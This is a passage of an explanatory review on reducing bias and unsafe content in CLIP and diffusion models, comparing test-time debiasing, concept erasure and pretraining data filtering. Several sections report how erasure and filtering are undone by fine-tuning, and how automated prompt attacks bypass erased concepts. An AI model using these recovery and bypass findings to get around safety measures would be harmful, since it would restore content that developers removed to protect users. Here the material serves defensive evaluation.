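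Much of the damage comes from correcting queries that need no correction, such as a search for bicycles. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether to correct each query. The method finds the picture that best matches the query, then checks how well descriptions of demographic groups match the same picture. If the query matches the picture barely better than those descriptions do, it is treated as sensitive.

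It then makes a few small changes to the encoder that processes the query. For ordinary queries, these changes only improve the match between text and pictures. For sensitive ones, they also favour pictures of under-represented groups. The encoder returns to its original state before the next query. The table shows the effect on age skew in face searches and on accuracy across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

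| Version | Age skew | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP model | 0.42 | 68.3% |
| Better matching only | 0.60 | 70.4% |
| Balancing for every query | 0.15 | 54.0% |
| Balancing for sensitive queries | 0.15 | 70.4% |

The selective version kept the full reduction in skew and avoided the loss of accuracy. Its accuracy is higher than the original model's mainly because a larger CLIP model scored the matches. In the gender experiment, accuracy was 70.4 per cent with the larger scoring model and 68.7 per cent with one the same size as the original, while gender skew was almost the same.

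These queries were easy to tell apart, since one test consisted of searches for faces and the other mostly of searches for objects. The method classified 99.9 per cent of the face searches as sensitive and 0.1 per cent of the ImageNet queries. Han and colleagues show that it can miss sensitive queries when the best match is a busy scene whose objects outweigh the person. The benefit also depended on the attribute. On FACET, a collection of images of people in natural settings, gender skew fell from 0.478 to 0.053 but age skew only from 0.744 to 0.742, perhaps because small or distant faces reveal little about age. The method handles one attribute at a time, and a query takes 111 or 467 milliseconds, depending on whether it is sensitive, instead of 4.5.

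### Redirecting a concept in a text-to-image model

Concept erasure retrains a text-to-image model so that a word such as "nudity" no longer leads to the pictures it used to. One of the best-known methods, ESD, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and uses it to compute a new target for each denoising step:

target = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with "nudity" − prediction without prompt)

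The bracketed term is the direction that adds nudity to a picture. Guidance normally moves the image in that direction, but ESD trains the model to move it the opposite way whenever the prompt contains "nudity", and η sets how far. UCE instead directly edits the layers that feed text into the image network, so that "nudity" has the same effect as an empty prompt. SalUn uses unsafe pictures to find the weights that respond most to the concept, then retrains those weights to connect the concept with safe pictures.

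Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and instead steer each generation step away from a list of unwanted words. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these with methods that change the weights, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used each method to suppress nudity, violence and horror together, and counted how many fewer unsafe images the model produced from 5,637 prompts. They also measured image quality on everyday scenes with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better.

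| Method | What it changes | Unsafe images removed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum strength | Generation steps | 92% | 33.4 |
| Negative prompt | Generation steps | 72% | 26.3 |
| SalUn | Weights | 64% | 24.7 |
| SLD, medium strength | Generation steps | 58% | 24.0 |
| MACE | Weights | 34% | 51.2 |
| AC | Weights | 29% | 19.3 |
| ESD-u | Weights | 5% | 17.8 |

Steering did best and needs no training, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch it off. Stronger SLD settings removed more unsafe images but lowered quality. This trade-off is less consistent across methods. MACE removed only a third of the unsafe images, yet had by far the worst quality.

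The figure for ESD-u is low partly because Chen and colleagues had it erase fourteen keywords at once. When they had it erase nudity alone, it removed between 62 and 81 per cent of nude images, depending on the set of prompts. Horror was the hardest theme for the retraining methods, and MACE sometimes produced more of it than the original model. Chen and colleagues point out that horror depends on mood and context, while nudity and violence usually involve particular things such as body parts or blood.

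### Stereotypes in generated images

Erasure suits a concept that should never appear. Stereotypes need a different correction. For example, a picture of a doctor must still show a person, so the aim is to change how often that person is a man. Chuang and colleagues applied their calibrated matrix to prompts before passing them to Stable Diffusion, which made the people in the generated images more varied.

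*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) shifts the prompt's vectors instead of removing part of them. It compares how the image network responds to "doctor" and to an explicit prompt such as "female doctor" during the first two denoising steps, which settle most of the picture's layout, then calculates the change to the vector for "doctor" that would best reproduce the response to "female doctor". The method averages such changes over several prompts and adds the result to the matching word's vector in any new prompt. It can also correct a single person in a picture of several people.

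A fixed shift cannot adapt to the size or direction of each stereotype. A shift towards women that balances the genders of the doctors would make the nurses even more female, so someone has to choose the direction and strength for each kind of prompt. The corpus statistics from an audit could guide that choice, since they predict which occupations the model associates with women and which with men.

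### Damage to other concepts

The model stores related concepts in overlapping parts of its weights, so erasing one can affect others. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured this with six erasure methods and 79 everyday objects. Their prompts combined the objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red metallic chair". Before erasure, the model drew the requested object about 92 per cent of the time. Afterwards, its success rate on concepts it should have kept was only 53 to 67 per cent, with the largest losses among those most similar to the erased one. Erasing "blue couch", for example, left it unable to draw a blue chair.

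Erasure was also incomplete. A model with "bird" erased still drew a red bird, and one with "vehicle" erased still drew cars and bicycles. For eight of eleven broad categories, prompts for specific members still worked at least 80 per cent of the time with nearly every method. Erasing the first object in prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant" also made the second object more likely to take on the first one's property. This happened in about 35 per cent of pictures before erasure and 52 to 62 per cent afterwards. The experiments left out people, so they do not measure side effects on how a model depicts particular groups.

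Erasing nudity from a model can damage its ability to follow unrelated instructions. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that specify the colours, positions or numbers of objects, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They also removed the nudity from 200 prompts, changing "a naked man" to "a man", and checked how well the pictures matched. The last two columns show the change from the original model's score.

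| Method | Nudity removed | Composition | Harmless versions of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | +1% | −2% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | −15% |
| ResAlign, utility version | 100% | −3% | −11% |
| ResAlign, safety version | 100% | −6% | −41% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −17% | −37% |
| ADV | 100% | −37% | −65% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −84% | −93% |

EraseDiff removed all the nudity by nearly destroying the model. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition, but ACE and UCE removed almost all the nudity with no average loss in composition. Although its average did not fall, ACE became 31 per cent worse at placing objects and 9 per cent better at textures. The composition score of ResAlign's safety version barely fell, but the last column shows that it became much worse at drawing the ordinary people closest to the erased concept.

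Much of this damage did not show up in FID. ADV's FID was 18.5, close to the original model's 17.9, although ADV had lost more than a third of its composition score. The erasure rates also depend on the test. Komaei Koma and colleagues used 200 prompts from a larger set. On the full set, Chen and colleagues found that UCE removed only 65 per cent of nude images.

### Telling removal from concealment

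A correction conceals an association if it changes the results of the developers' test but the model can still produce the association in other ways. Erased concepts can often be recovered, so a model that fails to draw something from the obvious prompt may still be able to draw it.

A correction affects only systems that use the part of the model it changes. Projection, Prompt Array and SANER change captions but not image vectors, so they don't affect a search that compares one photograph with another. They also don't affect a chat model built on CLIP's image encoder, because it never uses the corrected captions. To protect these systems, a developer has to correct the image encoder or the finished product.

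The simplest way to test a correction is to change the captions or images used to measure bias. In results that An and colleagues compiled for one CLIP model, projection reduced gender skew from 22.9 to 15.4 for captions with adjectives but increased it from 33.8 to 52.0 for captions that express stereotypes. Testers should use words and photographs that played no part in designing the correction, and check other groups too. They should also report how often each group receives the harmful label, because the gap between groups can shrink even when every group receives the label more often.

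Tests of an erased concept should include broader and narrower terms, synonyms and other languages. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used roughly 10,000 varied prompts for each of 33 concepts, and translated some of the prompts into five European languages. It also tested 100 words close in meaning to each erased concept, to see whether the model could still draw what it should have kept. None of the seven methods it compared was best on every measure.

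A control can show whether a correction works for the reason its developers give. For feature-based methods, the control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen features, as An and colleagues did. For projection, an investigator could subtract a random direction and check that the skew hardly changes. If the control reduces the skew as much as the correction does, the correction has probably just made the model less precise.

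Correcting a model's stereotypes need not remove its ability to recognise gender, since the CLIP models trained on balanced data kept that ability. A model that can no longer recognise women may score well on an association test but fail a user who asks for pictures of female engineers. The downstream tests should therefore include requests that name a group, as well as the searches, captions or conversations people will use the model for.

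## Choosing between filtering the data and correcting the model

A developer who finds a harmful association can change the data and retrain the model, or keep the data and correct the trained model. The choice depends on how much of the harm each remedy removes, whether the harm returns after further training, how the remedy affects the model's other abilities, what it costs, and whether it can deal with harms discovered later. Correction has a clear advantage for harms discovered later, because filtering something new out of the corpus means repeating the main training. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering before training expensive and incomplete, and describes changing the weights afterwards as the dominant practical alternative.

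Common practice doesn't show whether filtering the data or correcting the model works better. The clearest direct comparisons come from text-only language models, where researchers have run the same tests on models trained on filtered data and on corrected models.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to lack specialised knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and tested for that knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. More than 90 per cent of documents passed this search, so a slower classifier had to check only the rest. The classifier used about 0.8 per cent as much computation as training the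 model.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about this biology, but just as well on general tests. For comparison, the researchers corrected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. At first the two methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking was more effective on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was more effective when the questions were given without answer options.

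O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still resisted learning it. The researchers estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

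Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a research abstract that contained the answer, while models that also had circuit breaking did not. No model withstood the combination of fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. Image-editing tools may have a similar weakness, because a user can upload a picture of something the model never saw in training.

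### Why a fall of 2.9 points is a 33 per cent reduction

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the researchers counted only the accuracy above that level:

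share of knowledge kept = (accuracy with filtering − chance) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − chance)

The model kept (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25), or 0.67, of its above-chance accuracy, so it lost 33 per cent of its measurable knowledge. Correcting for chance is right, because without the correction even a model that knew nothing would appear to have lost only a quarter of its knowledge. This model's loss would appear to be only 9 per cent (2.9 ÷ 33.7). But the correction also makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, and if those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 44 per cent.

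Harmless abilities did not fall significantly at this filter setting. However, the classifier that did best on synthetic test documents made the filter worse when the researchers added it as a second check, and the model's harmful knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer choosing an image filter should likewise train a small model on the filtered data rather than rely on the classifier's test score alone. Chen, Tucker and colleagues did not compare filtering with correcting the model, and they left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

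### How long the protection lasts

Other experiments compare filtering with RMU, a correction that pushes a model's internal vectors for an unwanted subject towards a random direction. Their estimates of filtering's advantage are much less consistent. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), 13 million tokens of fine-tuning on the unwanted subject undid RMU, while undoing strict filtering took 92 million, about seven times as many.

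Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In their largest models, the effect of removing whole medical documents lasted only 1.5 times as long as RMU's, while the effect of removing just the medical words and phrases lasted 13 times as long. The advantage over RMU grew with model size.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered out medical text, and added a method that works during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, one step makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how much medical text it took to bring models with about a billion weights back to the level of an unfiltered model.

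| Method | Fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppression lasted 20 times as long as filtering alone, which gave way after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports filtered models that withstood 300 million. Part of the gap probably comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which can improve just because the model learns how such papers are written, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specialised facts. A claim that filtering survives fine-tuning therefore means little unless the test and the amount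 of training are given.

The weaker result for whole documents may be the better guide for images, since an image filter normally drops a whole image-text pair. Blurring part of a picture or deleting part of a caption would be the equivalent of removing single words.

### When toxic text makes correction easier

Filtering can also make a later correction less effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then tried several corrections, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes, and DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

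The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' output on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a rise means the model has become worse in general.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
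| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Toxic training data made the model more toxic without correction, but less toxic with any of these corrections. Strong steering does more damage to the model trained on toxic data, so the fairest comparison is between results with a similar loss. At a loss of about 2.85, toxicity was 8.2 with toxic data and 19.8 without. The benefit of including toxic data was greatest at around 10 per cent toxic text and shrank beyond that.

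Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than separate directions in its internal space, so a rare concept shares its direction with others, and steering against it disturbs those too. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction. Consistent with this, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text better in the models trained on 4chan.

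The advantage is less general than it appears in the table. On a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts, the two models had similar toxicity at the same loss of roughly 2.85, scoring 14.3 with toxic training data and 13.3 with clean data. Attacks designed to provoke harmful answers succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the strongly steered model trained with toxic data and 46 per cent against the equivalent model trained on clean data. With 200 prompts, chance could explain that difference.

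O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results and their own concern different kinds of harm. In their view, dangerous biology is precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents, whereas toxicity is a behavioral tendency that needs no special facts, so a model can be toxic without having read much toxic text. When they tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, filtering did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning.

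Rathi and Radford's results support the distinction. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models trained without medical words refused twice as often as the unfiltered model. Such a model only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so unfamiliarity doesn't help a model recognise it. The method of filtering mattered here too, because the model trained without medical documents also refused many harmless questions.

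### What carries over to images

Unsafe training pictures raised unsafe output in the image experiments, which is consistent with Li, Chen and colleagues' results for uncorrected models. It remains unclear whether those pictures also make a later correction more effective. The closest evidence is Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of ordinary CLIP with SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP reduced unsafe output somewhat more than filtering did, and the two together reduced it most. If unsafe pictures had helped as toxic text did, the model with SafeCLIP and unfiltered data should have had the lowest unsafe rate, but its rate was 3.4 points higher than that of the model with SafeCLIP and filtered data. This is not a full test, because SafeCLIP was in place throughout training and does not correct the image network. A better test would apply the same concept erasure to the filtered and unfiltered models. It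 would need no new pretraining, because Friedrich and colleagues have released both models for research.

The distinction between knowledge and propensity also applies to harms in images. Nudity, which responded strongly to filtering, resembles knowledge, while hateful scenes and occupational stereotypes are closer to propensities. For stereotypes, balancing the data avoids the problem that Li, Chen and colleagues describe, because it keeps many pictures of both men and women. The model can still learn a clear difference between them, which a later correction can use.

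Of the language-model results, resistance to fine-tuning is the least certain to carry over to image models. *Opt-In Art* (2024) trained an image model only on photographs and then taught it an artist's style from a few examples. The results were on a par with those of models trained on vast amounts of art, according to human ratings and automatic measures. If other visual concepts are as easy to add, filtering will protect image models much less durably than it protected the language models in *Deep Ignorance*. Creţu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can reintroduce a concept even after perfect filtering.

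Filtering became more effective in larger models for medical text, but there is no sign that it does in larger image models. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their image network, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 4.0 to 3.4 points.

Filtering took little computing in *Deep Ignorance*, but that may not hold for image-text data either. Labelling the pictures for Friedrich and colleagues' experiment took about three times as much computing as training one model. Their training runs were short, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. However, a blocklist of words is also a poor first check for pictures whose captions do not mention what they show. A small image classifier could check the pictures first and pass only doubtful cases to a slower one.

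### A gender stereotype in a CLIP model

Suppose a company runs an image search engine on an OpenCLIP model. Searches for "nurse" return mostly women and searches for "engineer" mostly men, and an audit finds the same imbalance in the training corpus. There are no harmful pictures to delete, so the company can either balance the data or correct the model.

Neither remedy is reliable enough alone. In the SigLIP comparison, balancing the data left most of the largest occupational gap. Calibrated projection reduced gender skew in some CLIP models and increased it in others, so its average performance is weak evidence of how it would affect this company's model.

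Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that links between gender and occupations weaken only in proportion to how long the model trains on balanced data. A brief round of balanced fine-tuning would therefore probably not fix this complaint, so the company should start with a correction to the captions, which takes effect without retraining. SANER is a good first candidate because searches that name a gender still work with it.

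The company should then test the correction on new photographs and occupations, and check that ordinary searches still work. If someone later complains about the results for "plumber", the company can test and adjust the correction the same day, whereas balancing the data would have no effect until the next model is trained.

A developer about to train a new CLIP model should first balance gender and occupation in the training data, because other companies will build products on the image vectors, which correcting captions doesn't change. The developer can then correct any gap that remains in text searches. No published experiment appears to apply both remedies to the same CLIP model, so the developer should compare four versions: one with neither remedy, one with balanced data, one with the correction, and one with both.

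### Nudity in an open-weight text-to-image model

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a text-to-image model and does not want it to produce nudity. Anyone who downloads the model can remove a prompt filter or switch off steering, so only remedies built into the weights offer much protection.

At release, erasure appears more effective than filtering. Filtering out flagged images reduced nude outputs by 40 per cent in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, while several erasure methods reduced them by 90 per cent or more in other tests. However, the strongest erasure often damaged other abilities, and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) reports a significant trade-off between the strength of a defence and image quality. Filtering had almost no measurable effect on average quality.

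Erasure works less well after the developer releases the model. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on four photographs of a dog, as a user might do to make pictures of a pet. The table gives their results for guns. The last two columns give results under an automated attack that searches for prompts that bypass the erasure.

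| Method | Success rate before | After | Under attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

SHACE is the researchers' own method. They noticed that some attention heads, which are parts of the image network, change little during fine-tuning and tend to return to their original behaviour after an erasure. SHACE leaves 30 of these heads untouched and makes its changes elsewhere. Without that protection, the same method went from 0 to 34 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee resistance to someone who deliberately trains the concept back in. *TEA* (2026), which adjusts the text encoder, does not cover attackers who change the weights.

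Fine-tuning on safe pictures also weakened the effect of filtering, reducing its benefit for unsafe content in general from 4.0 points to 1.3. These figures don't show which remedy lasts longer, because they concern different models, concepts and kinds of fine-tuning. The evidence that filtering lasts longer still comes mainly from work on text.

The developer therefore needs both to filter the data and to correct the model. Filtering for nudity comes first because it cannot be added later without retraining. Choosing a safety-tuned text encoder also comes before training because, as Friedrich and colleagues point out, developers cannot easily swap a frozen encoder once pretraining has begun. Erasure comes last, after the developer's own fine-tuning, which could otherwise undo it.

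Before release, the developer should fine-tune copies of the model on several harmless subjects, using more than one method, and measure nudity in the output again. It should also check drawings of clothed people and other subjects close to the removed material. If nudity returns after fine-tuning on a few pictures of a dog, the erasure is not ready. If it returns only after deliberate training on nude images, no known remedy would reliably have prevented that, and the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights. If it keeps them private, it can still block prompts and check outputs when a new problem appears, but once it has published them, it can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.
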